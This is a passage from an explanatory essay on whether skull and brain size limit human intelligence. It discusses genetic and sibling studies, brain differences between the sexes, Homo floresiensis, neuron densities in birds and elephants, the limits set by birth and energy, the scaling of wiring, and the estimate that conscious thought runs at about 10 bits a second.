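Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, combined genetic data on brain or head size from 47,316 people and compared the results with an earlier study of intelligence in 269,867 people. All 24 of the leading variants for a larger brain were also associated with higher intelligence scores. If the direction of each association had been random, the chance of this would have been about one in 17 million. Of the 243 leading variants for higher intelligence, only 151, or 62%, were also associated with a larger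 brain.

Lee and Morris take this pattern as evidence that the link is "probably causal". But Jansen and colleagues also used the variants to estimate the effect in each direction, and the estimates were nearly equal, at 0.154 for brain size on intelligence and 0.139 for intelligence on brain size. They concluded that each trait might influence the other. Intelligence seems unlikely to do much to enlarge a skull that has almost finished growing by late childhood. More likely, some variants affect both traits by separate routes, which would violate an assumption of the method.

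Jansen and colleagues linked 92 genes to both brain size and intelligence, and most of these genes take part in signals that control cell growth. Such a gene could enlarge the brain and also change how its cells mature and connect, and the second effect might be what raises test scores. The gene would then be linked to both larger brains and higher scores even if size itself had no effect on intelligence.

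Another explanation is that the genes affect growth in general, and the brain grows along with everything else. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* counts against this, because it found that genes for a larger head in infancy also predict higher test scores, but found no evidence that genes affecting a baby's weight or length do.

In their own genetic analysis, Lee and colleagues found a lopsided pattern across many more variants, including ones too weak to stand out individually. They estimated how much of the genetic influence on skull volume carries over to years of education at 0.72, on a scale where 1 would mean that all of it does. But years of education depend on persistence, health and money as well as intelligence.

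Lee is also the first author of the 2025 reassessment, which is more cautious. He and Morris report that the perfect match between the 24 variants weakens when larger studies add more variants for brain size. They suggest that total volume may be a stand-in for something else, possibly the number of nerve cells in certain important regions. If it is the number of cells that matters, the larger skull in Jastrow's argument would raise intelligence only if it came with more nerve cells in those regions.

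The evidence as a whole favours some causal effect of brain size on intelligence, because the sibling and genetic studies both support one and have different weaknesses. The effect is probably smaller than the correlation among unrelated people suggests, and volume itself may not be what causes it.

### From cubic centimetres to IQ points

These correlations can be used to estimate how much intelligence humans would have lost if their brains really did shrink after the Ice Age. With a correlation of 0.24, a person whose brain is one SD larger than average has an expected IQ 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. The SD of cranial capacity is about 145 cc, so a fall of 117 cc is 0.8 SDs and predicts a loss of 2.9 points, and a fall of 159 cc is 1.1 SDs and predicts a loss of 3.9 points. Using the sibling correlation of 0.18 instead gives losses of 2.2 and 3.0 points.

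The predicted loss is therefore about 2 to 4 points, roughly as much as one person's score might change between two sittings of the same test. This estimate uses an SD of 145 cc, which describes skulls from many places and periods. The brain volumes of the British volunteers had an SD of only 111 cc. With that smaller SD, the predicted loss from a fall of 159 cc would be about 5 points.

All these figures assume that the link is causal and was the same in the past. They also assume that population averages follow the same rule as differences between individuals, which may well be false. By the same calculation, the 81 ml that Americans in the Framingham study gained between the 1930s and the 1970s would have added about 2 IQ points, a small part of the rise in average scores over those decades. A correlation measured among ordinary adults is also a poor guide to brains far outside the normal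 range, such as one twice the usual size.

### Men's brains are larger, but men do not score higher

The rule for individuals does not hold when comparing the averages of men and women. According to Cox and colleagues, men's brains are on average 1.41 SDs (roughly 125 cc) larger than women's. At 3.6 IQ points per SD, men's average IQ should be about 5 points higher, but studies find little or no difference in average scores.

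Within each sex, people with larger brains tend to score a little higher on intelligence tests, but the large gap in average brain volume between men and women has no matching gap in scores. Cox and colleagues found that the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence did not differ significantly between the sexes, so a link found only in men does not explain the mismatch.

The usual explanation is that men have larger bodies, and larger bodies tend to have larger brains whether or not the extra tissue contributes to thinking. Body size may explain part of the gap between the sexes, but it can't fully explain the link between brain volume and intelligence, because Nave and colleagues still found a correlation after adjusting for height.

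Counting nerve cells instead of measuring volume doesn't solve the puzzle either. In 1997 the Danish researchers Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated from 94 brains that the cortex has about 23 billion nerve cells in men and 19 billion in women. Women apparently reach the same average score with 16% fewer cortical cells. Men's extra cells may be in regions that matter little for the tests, or women's brains may compensate for having fewer cells in some other way, such as a different arrangement of connections. Cox and colleagues mention this kind of compensation as a possibility, but nobody has shown how it would work.

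Equal average scores are also slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the designers of some intelligence tests leave out questions that strongly favour one sex. But this could not easily hide a general advantage, which should show up in nearly every kind of question.

The average difference in brain size between men and women today (125 cc) is about as large as the disputed difference between Ice Age and modern skulls (117 or 159 cc). If the difference between men and women has no visible effect on their average scores, we should not be confident that a similar difference affected the scores of groups living thousands of years apart. The real loss may therefore be smaller than the estimated 2 to 4 points, and could be zero.

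### A human species with a third of our brain volume

Differences of 100 or 150 cc are small compared with those between human species. In 2003, archaeologists in Liang Bua, a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, found the skeleton of an adult about a metre tall, from a species they named *Homo floresiensis*. A later CT scan measured its braincase at 426 cc, about a third of the modern average and close to that of a chimpanzee.

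The bones are between about 100,000 and 60,000 years old. The same deposits contain thousands of stone tools, mostly sharp flakes struck from larger stones, and the remains of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of the elephant. No other human species is known from the island at that time, so *Homo floresiensis* almost certainly made the tools. Some researchers argued at first that the skeleton belonged to a modern human with a disorder that stunts the brain, but most specialists reject this because of the shape of the wrist and shoulder and the remains of several other small individuals.

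Making a stone flake takes some understanding, because the toolmaker has to choose a suitable stone, find an edge with the right angle, and hit it at the right point with the right force. A brain of 426 cc was evidently enough for that. But the tools are simple, and human relatives with brains not much larger had made similar ones in Africa more than two million years earlier. Excavators have found no sign in the cave that *Homo floresiensis* made art, ornaments or complex weapons. The species shows that brain volume is a poor guide to whether an animal can make stone tools, but not that a 426 cc brain could do everything ours can.

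Knowing the ancestry of *Homo floresiensis* would help to settle how much a brain can shrink without losing its abilities. If the species descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was at least twice as large, then its lineage lost half or more of its brain size and still made tools. If its ancestors always had small brains, there was no such reduction. Researchers still disagree about its ancestry.

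### More nerve cells in less space

Birds provide a stronger case against judging a brain by its volume, because people can watch what they do. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave ravens a simple test of self-control. They trained the birds to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends, then replaced it with a transparent one. An impulsive animal pecks at the food through the wall. Ravens went round to the open end as reliably as chimpanzees had in an earlier study, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 20 times as heavy. One task cannot measure general intelligence, but crows and parrots also do well on tests of memory, tool use and planning.

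In the same year, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues offered an explanation in a study of 28 bird species. They dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei from nerve cells, and counted them in small samples under a microscope. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had about twice as many nerve cells as primates with brains of the same weight. Many of these cells were in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds roughly to the mammalian cortex.

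The table sets two of their birds beside three mammals whose brain cells researchers have counted by the same method.

| Animal | Brain weight | Nerve cells in the whole brain | Nerve cells in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
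| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The macaw has slightly more nerve cells in its pallium than the monkey has in its cortex, though its brain weighs only a quarter as much. Across the whole brain, it has about 150 million nerve cells per gram, compared with about 57 million in a human. Brain tissue can therefore hold many more cells per gram than ours does, which weakens Jastrow's assumption that a skull of fixed size sets a fixed limit on what it can hold. But signals in a macaw's brain travel only short distances, so the same density might not work in a human head.

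### Where the cells are and how they connect

An elephant's brain weighs three times as much as a human brain and has three times as many nerve cells, yet no one has found elephants to be more intelligent than people. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2014 that almost 98% of the elephant's nerve cells were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as ours but has only a third as many nerve cells. The researchers suggested that the enormous cerebellum might serve the trunk, which is unusually sensitive and contains tens of thousands of bundles of muscle. Their count comes from a single animal, but the imbalance is far too large for ordinary differences between elephants to explain.

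Location also matters within the human brain, though much less. Cox and colleagues compared general intelligence with the volume of separate brain regions. The correlation was about 0.25 for the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, between 0.17 and 0.22 for several areas at the front of the brain, and only 0.07 to 0.10 for the parietal regions. Parietal growth did much to make the modern braincase round, so the weak parietal correlation fits the finding by Molz and colleagues that roundness has no significant genetic overlap with general mental performance.

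Humans have more cells in the cortex than any other animal in the table, but at least one dolphin seems to have more than humans. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion nerve cells in its cortex. They counted cells in thin slices of tissue, a different method from the one behind the table, but the same approach gives only about 20 billion for humans. Pilot whales have complex social lives and may be more intelligent than tests have been able to show. Still, it would be surprising if they were more intelligent than people, so the number of cortical cells can't be the only thing that matters.

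The obvious remaining explanation is how the cells connect, which is also the hardest to study. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that people whose nerve cells have sparser but better organised branches score higher than their brain volume would predict. Their own measures of the fine structure of white matter correlated with general intelligence at only 0.09 and −0.07, much more weakly than volume did. Five scan measures together, including the volumes of grey and white matter, accounted for 13.6% of the variation in general intelligence among people over 63, but only 5.4% among younger participants. Some of what these scans detect may therefore be damage from ageing rather than the differences in wiring that make some healthy young adults more intelligent than others.

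The scans are also coarse. The smallest unit in these MRI images is a cube one or two millimetres across, which in the cortex contains tens of thousands of nerve cells with many millions of connections. Two brains could look identical on a scan and still differ in nearly every connection.

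## A human brain of twice the size: what birth, energy and wiring would allow

If a person's brain doubled from 1,350 cc to 2,700 cc while the rest of the body stayed the same, a head of the same shape would be 26% longer, wider and taller, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Its circumference would grow from 56 cm to about 70 cm, and the neck would carry an extra 1.4 kg, roughly the weight of a motorcycle helmet. Working out what else such a brain would need helps to test Jastrow's claim that the skull limits intelligence. Some of the obstacles come from physics and would apply to any brain made of nerve cells, while others come from conditions that human ancestors lived in and that have since changed.

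### What a straight line predicts

The extra 1,350 cc is about 9.3 SDs of cranial capacity if one SD is 145 cc. If the weak relationship between brain size and test scores stayed linear up to that size, the correlation of 0.24 among unrelated people would predict a gain of 34 IQ points, and the sibling correlation of 0.18 would predict 25. With the SD of 111 cc found in British volunteers, the predicted gains would be 44 and 33 points.

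These figures prove very little. Nearly everyone has a cranial capacity between about 900 and 1,800 cc, so the doubled brain is three times as far from the average as the largest brains researchers normally see. The rule already fails for the 125 cc difference between men and women. The result would also depend on what filled the extra space. People with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows abnormally large, often have learning disabilities or epilepsy. Jastrow's bottleneck in attention might also remain.

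The predicted gain of 34 points would take an average person to 134, a score that about one person in 85 already reaches without a brain of twice the size. If the straight line were right, enlarging the brain would be an inefficient way to raise intelligence.

### Getting the head through the pelvis

In 1960 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma. He argued that upright walking favours a small pelvis, but delivering a large-brained baby requires a large one. He suggested that natural selection had favoured earlier births, when the head could still fit through, and that this is why human newborns are so helpless.

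Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) disputed nearly all of this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality means helplessness at birth). Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight, and the newborn's brain is 47% larger than a gorilla's. They also found no evidence that wide hips make walking harder. In 15 men and women, the distance between the hip joints did not predict how hard the hip muscles had to work to keep the body upright. They calculated that a newborn brain of 640 cc, compared with 350 to 400 cc today, would need a birth canal about 3 cm wider at the entrance. Some women already have a pelvis that wide.

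"Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality" proposes that the mother's metabolism, rather than the width of her pelvis, limits the length of pregnancy and the growth of the fetus. Late in pregnancy she uses energy at about twice her resting rate before pregnancy, and the paper argues that she cannot sustain much more. On this hypothesis, labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply.

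This ceiling, about 2.1 times the resting rate, came from a single study of 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies with 303 women. The average exceeded the ceiling in four of the studies, three of which had 22 women or fewer, while the fourth had 63. Across all 12, the mothers' energy use was still rising late in pregnancy. Cordey and colleagues calculated that babies would weigh 4.9 kg at birth if they grew until the mother's energy use reached the ceiling. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) adds that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, so pregnancy evidently doesn't take them to their maximum. The metabolic ceiling therefore looks like a poor explanation for the timing of birth.

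That does not make Washburn right, but a broader version of his dilemma has survived. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, accept that human pregnancy is not cut short but still think a roomy birth canal has disadvantages. When they reanalysed 348 walking trials by 23 women, the estimated energy use of the hip muscles rose slightly with hip width. A wide canal also raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders such as prolapse, in which the organs above sag. These disorders could be disabling or fatal before modern medicine. *Humans are not unique*, a 2026 review, finds that difficult birth is common in placental mammals, most of which walk on four legs, so upright walking can't be the whole explanation for it.

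The pelvis limits the size of a newborn's brain, but this does not rule out a larger adult brain, because most growth happens after birth. A human newborn's brain is about 28% the size of its mother's. If the doubled brain kept that proportion, the newborn's would be about 750 cc, larger even than the one Dunsworth and colleagues considered, and few women could deliver it safely. But the baby could instead be born with a brain the size of a newborn's today and grow more afterwards, adding about 2,325 cc instead of 975 cc. Brain scans put the end of growth at about age 12, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). At the same average rate, the doubled brain would still be growing in the person's late twenties. Faster growth would shorten this but require more food in childhood.

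### What Caesarean sections change

A caesarean section removes even that limit for mothers who can get one. Surgeons now deliver more than one baby in five this way, so human heads might evolve to be larger.

*Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation for why selection has not made the pelvis wide enough for every birth to be safe. Larger babies survive better, and narrower birth canals cause fewer pelvic floor problems, so a tighter fit is slightly better until the baby gets stuck. At that point, the cliff edge of the title, the chance of survival drops suddenly. The population with the best average survival has a typical fit close to this limit, and because people vary, a few babies will always be too large for their mother's birth canal. Between 3 and 6% of births worldwide are obstructed.

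Caesareans save mothers and babies who would have died, and the survivors can pass on genes for large heads or narrow hips. The model predicts that this has already caused a relative increase of 10 to 20% in the share of births in which the baby doesn't fit through the pelvis. *Risk of Caesarean Section is Heritable*, from Cincinnati Children's, whose researchers took part in the work, puts the increase at about half a percentage point. If the share rose from 3 to 3.5%, the average fit between baby and pelvis would have shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and narrower hips alone could explain that shift.

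The prediction came from mathematics, not from measured pelvises, as Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge. The rise in Caesareans doesn't confirm it, since doctors also operate because of legal worries, hospital routine and the decline of other ways to free a stuck baby. *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’* (2025) found that surgical birth is more likely in some American family lines, but relatives share diets and attitudes to surgery as well as genes. Better nutrition could also worsen the fit between baby and pelvis, because a well-fed woman whose own mother was poorly nourished may carry a large baby in a pelvis that stayed small.

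In 2026, Watson and colleagues tested the model more directly by combining several measurements into a score for how well baby and pelvis fit. Their results support the model, according to KLI, an Austrian research institute. Mitteroecker co-wrote the study, so an independent test would be useful. Even if the model is right, the penalty it describes has weakened. Selection would enlarge adult brains only if people with larger brains also had more children.

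### Feeding twice as many nerve cells

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the science writer Douglas Fox. The energy a doubled brain would use depends on how many nerve cells it contains. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that, among primates, the volume of the cortex grows almost exactly in proportion to its number of nerve cells. In rodents, a cortex of twice the volume has only about 50% more cells. A human cortex doubled on the primate pattern would therefore have nearly twice as many nerve cells, if a rule that holds between species also holds when the brain of one species grows larger.

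The brain uses 20 of every 100 units of energy that the body burns at rest. If the number of brain cells doubled and each cell used as much energy as before, the brain would use 40 units out of 120, or a third.

Doubling the brain would take little extra food. Women in the wealthy countries that Cordey and colleagues surveyed burn about 1,335 kilocalories a day at rest and 2,405 in total when they are not pregnant. A second brain's worth of tissue would add about 270 kilocalories a day, which is 11% of that total and about the energy in three slices of bread.

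Babies would have a harder time meeting the energy needs of a larger brain, because a newborn's brain already uses 65% of its resting energy. If a newborn's brain were twice the usual size, the baby's resting energy needs would rise by 65%, and the brain would use nearly four-fifths of the total. Most of that energy would have to come from the mother's milk or from formula.

For human ancestors, 270 kilocalories a day could have been a serious burden. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated how many hours a day a primate must spend eating raw food to support a body and brain of a given size. Great apes spend most of the day feeding, and a gorilla could not eat for long enough to support a brain with as many cells as ours. A human living on wild, raw food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. The researchers argued that *Homo erectus* overcame this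 limit by learning to cook, which softens food and lets the gut extract more energy from it.

The calculation explains well why gorillas have small brains for their size. Its account of *Homo erectus* is less secure, because clear signs of regular fire use appear long after the species' brain first grew. Early *Homo erectus* could have gained extra energy without cooking, for instance by eating more meat or pounding tough plants. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* (2025) links a rise in cranial volume after 400,000 years ago to the spread of hearths at high latitudes. It suggests that warmth and a longer working day may have mattered as much as cooked meals.

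People with plenty of food no longer face the energy limit that Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel described. Many of them already eat more than enough surplus calories to fuel a second brain. The limit still applies wherever food runs short, and a child with a doubled brain would probably be among the first to suffer in a famine. But the limit depends on harvests and incomes, and people have already raised it.

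### Longer paths need thicker fibres

The longer distances in a larger brain are harder to overcome than its greater need for energy. In a brain of twice the volume, the average path is 26% longer. A signal that travels at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cover 15 cm and 19 milliseconds to cover 19 cm. The extra 4 milliseconds is tiny compared with the fifth of a second a person needs to react to a flash of light, but a train of thought involves many such signals, and the delays add up.

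The brain could compensate with faster fibres, but they would take up more room. A nerve signal is a change in voltage that moves along a fibre, called an axon, as each stretch of membrane sets off the next. Current flows more easily through a wide core than a narrow one, so in a thick axon the change reaches further ahead and triggers the next stretch sooner. In a bare axon, doubling the width doubles the energy used but makes the signal only about 40% faster. Many long axons have a fatty insulation called myelin, and in these the signal's speed rises roughly in proportion to the width.

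For signals to cross the doubled brain in the same time as today, each insulated axon would have to be 26% thicker as well as 26% longer, so it would fill twice the space. There would also be twice as many axons, one for each nerve cell, so the long-distance wiring would need four times its present volume in a brain that had only doubled. The real figure would be higher, because the extra wiring would push everything further apart.

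The brain could also keep its axons the same thickness, with longer signal delays, or have fewer long connections. Larger brains in nature do some of both. The table compares these options for a brain with twice the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and their local connections. The long axons make up the white matter.

| How the larger brain is wired | White matter needed | Delay on long paths |
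|---|---|---|
| Same connections per cell, thicker axons | 4 times | Unchanged |
| Same connections per cell, same thickness | 2.5 times | 26% longer |
| The pattern across mammal species | About 2.3 times | Somewhat longer |

The last row uses a rule that Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2000. Across 59 mammal species, they found that white matter increases as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. Under this rule, doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. Primates seem to follow a similar rule. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* estimated the exponent in monkeys, apes and humans at 1.18, with a margin of error that includes 1.23. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that white matter also increases faster than grey matter across 14 primate species.

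The mammals' 2.3 is lower than the 2.5 in the row above because larger brains limit long connections by grouping cells with similar jobs into tightly connected modules, with relatively few axons between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that these specialised areas, which biologists used to regard as a mark of intelligence, may be little more than a way of coping with size. Having fewer long connections could be a drawback, since a 2009 brain-scanning study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

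Doubling the brain's volume would nearly double its grey matter, even if white matter grew faster, as it does in larger mammal brains. Grey matter fills roughly 55% of the main part of an adult human brain, and white matter fills the other 45%. If the total volume doubled and the mammalian pattern held, grey matter would grow by about 87%, and white matter's share would rise to 49%.

### A hard ceiling or diminishing returns?

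Most of the constraints in Fox's article are trade-offs, although it is sometimes taken as proof that human brains have reached a physical limit. The strongest evidence for a true limit concerns how thin an axon can be. Axons carry signals by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the membrane. Heat can make these valves open at random. A thick axon has so many valves that one opening by accident hardly matters, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues at Cambridge calculated that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

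This limit follows from the size of the proteins and the warmth of the body, so neither diet nor surgery can change it. It rules out improving the brain by shrinking its wiring indefinitely. It doesn't set a maximum brain size or show that human nerve cells are packed as tightly as possible, and a macaw's brain has more than twice as many per gram. Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects each addition to require more resources and help less.

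In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman showed that in monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter grows in proportion to total brain volume, while white matter grows faster. He argued that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cc and that a still larger brain would work less efficiently. That peak is 2.6 times today's average, so a doubled brain would fall well short of it. The estimate assumes that the brain's design stays the same, and no primate has a brain large enough to test it.

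In a GreaterWrong forum thread about Fox's article, one reader asked why all the same reasons wouldn't apply to a chimpanzee. They would, because a biologist who knew only brains of 400 cc could have correctly pointed out that a larger one would use more energy, work more slowly and contain more wiring. Human ancestors' brains tripled in size anyway. Knowing that these drawbacks increase with size isn't enough to work out where growth must stop unless we also measure the benefits.

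Physics doesn't forbid a brain of 2,700 cc, since elephants grow and supply much larger ones, of more than 4,000 g. The elephant example doesn't show that the extra tissue would make a person more intelligent.

### Why brains stopped growing

The human body can support a brain larger than the average of 1,350 cc. One Neanderthal skull held 1,740 cc, and Turgenev wrote his novels with a brain that reportedly weighed about 2,000 g. The average most likely levelled off because the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

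Jeffrey Stibel argued in 2025 that large brains carried a risk of extinction. He analysed about 800 skulls from across the genus *Homo*, according to *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). Brain size grew more slowly after about 300,000 years ago and peaked about 100,000 years ago. Since then, brains have been larger in cold periods than in warm ones. Stibel infers that large brains became a liability in warm climates because they need so much energy and give off so much heat. On his account, populations that failed to adapt may have died out, while the survivors shifted some of their mental work onto tools, language and shared customs.

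Larger brains could plausibly make overheating and hunger more likely, but there is little evidence that they lead to extinction. The last 100,000 years include only one full warm period between ice ages, the Holocene, so the difference he found between cold and warm periods may largely reflect the well-known shrinkage of brains after the Ice Age, which need not have been caused by heat. The species that died out don't fit the idea well either. Neanderthals had large brains but disappeared during a glacial period, when overheating should have been least of a problem, and *Homo floresiensis* died out despite having a small brain.

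Studies of other mammals disagree about whether large brains are dangerous. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that the mammals that died out around the end of the Ice Age had smaller brains for their body size than those that survived. In Inside Science, the biologist Manuela González-Suárez called large brains "bad news" for most of the mammals she had studied, because large-brained species breed slowly, but she made an exception for humans. Among primates, the closest comparison, *Slowly but Surely* (2025) found that the young of larger-brained species survive better. The risk Stibel describes may have been real in particular places and times, but it does not look like a general rule.

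González-Forero and Gómez-Robles offer an explanation that does not require a disaster. They compared the fossil record with the predictions of an existing mathematical model, which González-Forero had helped to develop, of how the growing body divides its energy between the brain, the reproductive organs and everything else. The model reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, and in it large brains evolved as a by-product of selection for fertility. By the time brains reached modern size, they were slightly larger than was good for their owners, and the model produced a small decrease of about 20 g. The model assumes, however, that brain size does not affect a person's chance of survival. As the researchers acknowledge, this leaves out the most obvious benefit of intelligence, so there is reason to be cautious about the result that large brains were a by-product.

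Another, more plausible result from the model is that brains evolved to be smaller when people could rely on the skills of others. A hunter who can follow a good tracker gains less from being one himself, and the energy he saves by having a smaller brain can go into raising children. This would explain why brain growth might stop while food was still available and the pelvis could still have widened. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have since made large brains much less of a burden for many people, but neither leads people with larger brains to have more children than others.

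## Ten bits a second: the limit on how much a person can attend to

Laboratory evidence supports much of Jastrow's claim in Time that a "wiring defect" keeps people from handling several streams of information at once. People can usually make only one conscious decision at a time, and only a few each second. But the limit seems to come from the brain's organization rather than its volume, and it may not be a defect in an animal with only one body.

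### Counting bits at a keyboard

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, made the best-known estimate of this limit. Their paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2025) puts the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can pick out one of four possibilities, and twenty can pick out one of about a million. If a player in the game Twenty Questions takes a few seconds to think of one thing out of a million, the choice contains about 20 bits, so the player is choosing at 10 bits a second or less.

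Zheng and Meister apply this to typing with the example of an expert who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five letters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A reader of English can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter adds only about 1 bit to what the reader already knows. It would add 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. Ten keystrokes a second therefore carry about 10 bits a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes this as a choice each second among about 1,000 strings of letters that could plausibly come next.

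Most people are slower than this. According to The New York Times (2024), an analysis of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, which works out at about 4 bits a second.

The limit seems to come from thinking rather than from slow fingers. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, although their fingers are as quick as before. Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests are a better test because players study the cube before they turn it. One record holder needed 5.5 seconds to take in one of about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements. That is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement.

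If the hands are not the bottleneck, connecting a brain directly to a computer should not help much. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would communicate through one at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, because every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies. The brain may produce plans faster than the body can carry them out, though nobody has measured this.

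### From memory contests to reading

The table gives a selection of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected, many of them from champions or highly practised people.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing a string of ones and zeros for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
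| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects shown for half a second | 30–50 |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits a second" is a rough summary. The three highest estimates are probably too high. The speech estimate adjusts much less for the predictability of language than the typing estimate does. At 1 bit a letter, a presenter speaking at 160 words a minute conveys only 13 bits a second. The reading estimate assumes 28 to 45 letters a second, or 340 to 540 words a minute. But Zheng and Meister write that skimmers triple their rate to reach 700 words a minute, which implies a normal speed of about 230 words a minute, or 19 bits a second.

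In the object test, viewers saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If they were choosing from about 1,000 familiar nouns, each name conveyed about 10 bits, so two names in half a second gave a rate of 40 bits a second. But people can keep identifying a picture after it disappears. If the viewers needed a full second, the rate was 20 bits a second.

### A fast periphery and a slow core

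Zheng and Meister contrast these rates with the flow of information from the senses. Each cone, a type of cell in the eye used for daylight vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels of light, which is 6.6 bits. Its signal changes quickly enough for about 40 independent readings a second, so one cone can transmit roughly 270 bits a second. The 6 million cones in one eye could together transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. That is about 100 million times the typist's output, a ratio Zheng and Meister suggest may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

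The ratio is somewhat inflated. The estimate for the eye is a maximum, reached only if every cone received its own rapidly changing signal. In a real scene, neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light, so much of what they send is as predictable as the "u" after a "q". The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second, which reduces the ratio to 10 million. Even if the true ratio were only 100,000, the brain would discard nearly everything the eyes take in.

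Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" part that deals with the senses and muscles and an "inner" part that decides what to do. The outer brain works in parallel. The first visual area of the cortex, for example, has about 10,000 modules that analyse different small patches of the scene at the same time. The inner brain appears to handle one thing at a time. A guest at a party hears every conversation in range but can follow only one. A chess grandmaster also considers possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage.

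Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each. Those thoughts would total 10,000 bits a second, still only a 100,000th of what the cones of one eye could send.

### What the estimate leaves out

The typing calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, how she holds her wrists and how she stays upright in her chair, because none of these changes the text. Her brain and spinal cord still have to control them. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in Nature Neuroscience titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

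In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle tries to estimate part of what is missing. Angle works for a maker of brain implants and so has a commercial interest in a higher number. The estimate treats the body as 14 groups of joints, each of which can take ten positions and change ten times a second. Choosing one of ten positions takes 3.3 bits, so the total is about 465 bits a second. This overestimates the information, because joints move smoothly and together, and one position largely predicts the next. Correcting for this predictability could reduce the figure a great deal, just as it reduced the typist's 4.7 bits a letter to 1. Even so, controlling posture probably takes more than 10 bits a second.

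Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their reply concerns learning rather than movement, so it does not answer an objection about keeping one's balance. They use the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a range of angles of about 40 degrees instead of 180. From this narrowing, they calculate that the kittens' brains absorbed only about 2 bits. The example may show that the brain learns little from the statistics of its surroundings.

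Jiang reconciles the two positions by treating the 10 bits as a count of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. The fingers, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube then convert each decision into a long, precise movement. Similarly, a few spoken words can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject.

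The estimate also leaves out the work of finding a good answer. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves makes a choice worth at most 5 bits, whether she is a beginner or a world champion. The champion's move is better because of the thinking behind it, which counting bits of output cannot measure. A rate of 10 bits a second is therefore not a measure of intelligence. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts that Shannon warned against applying his theory too freely outside mathematics.

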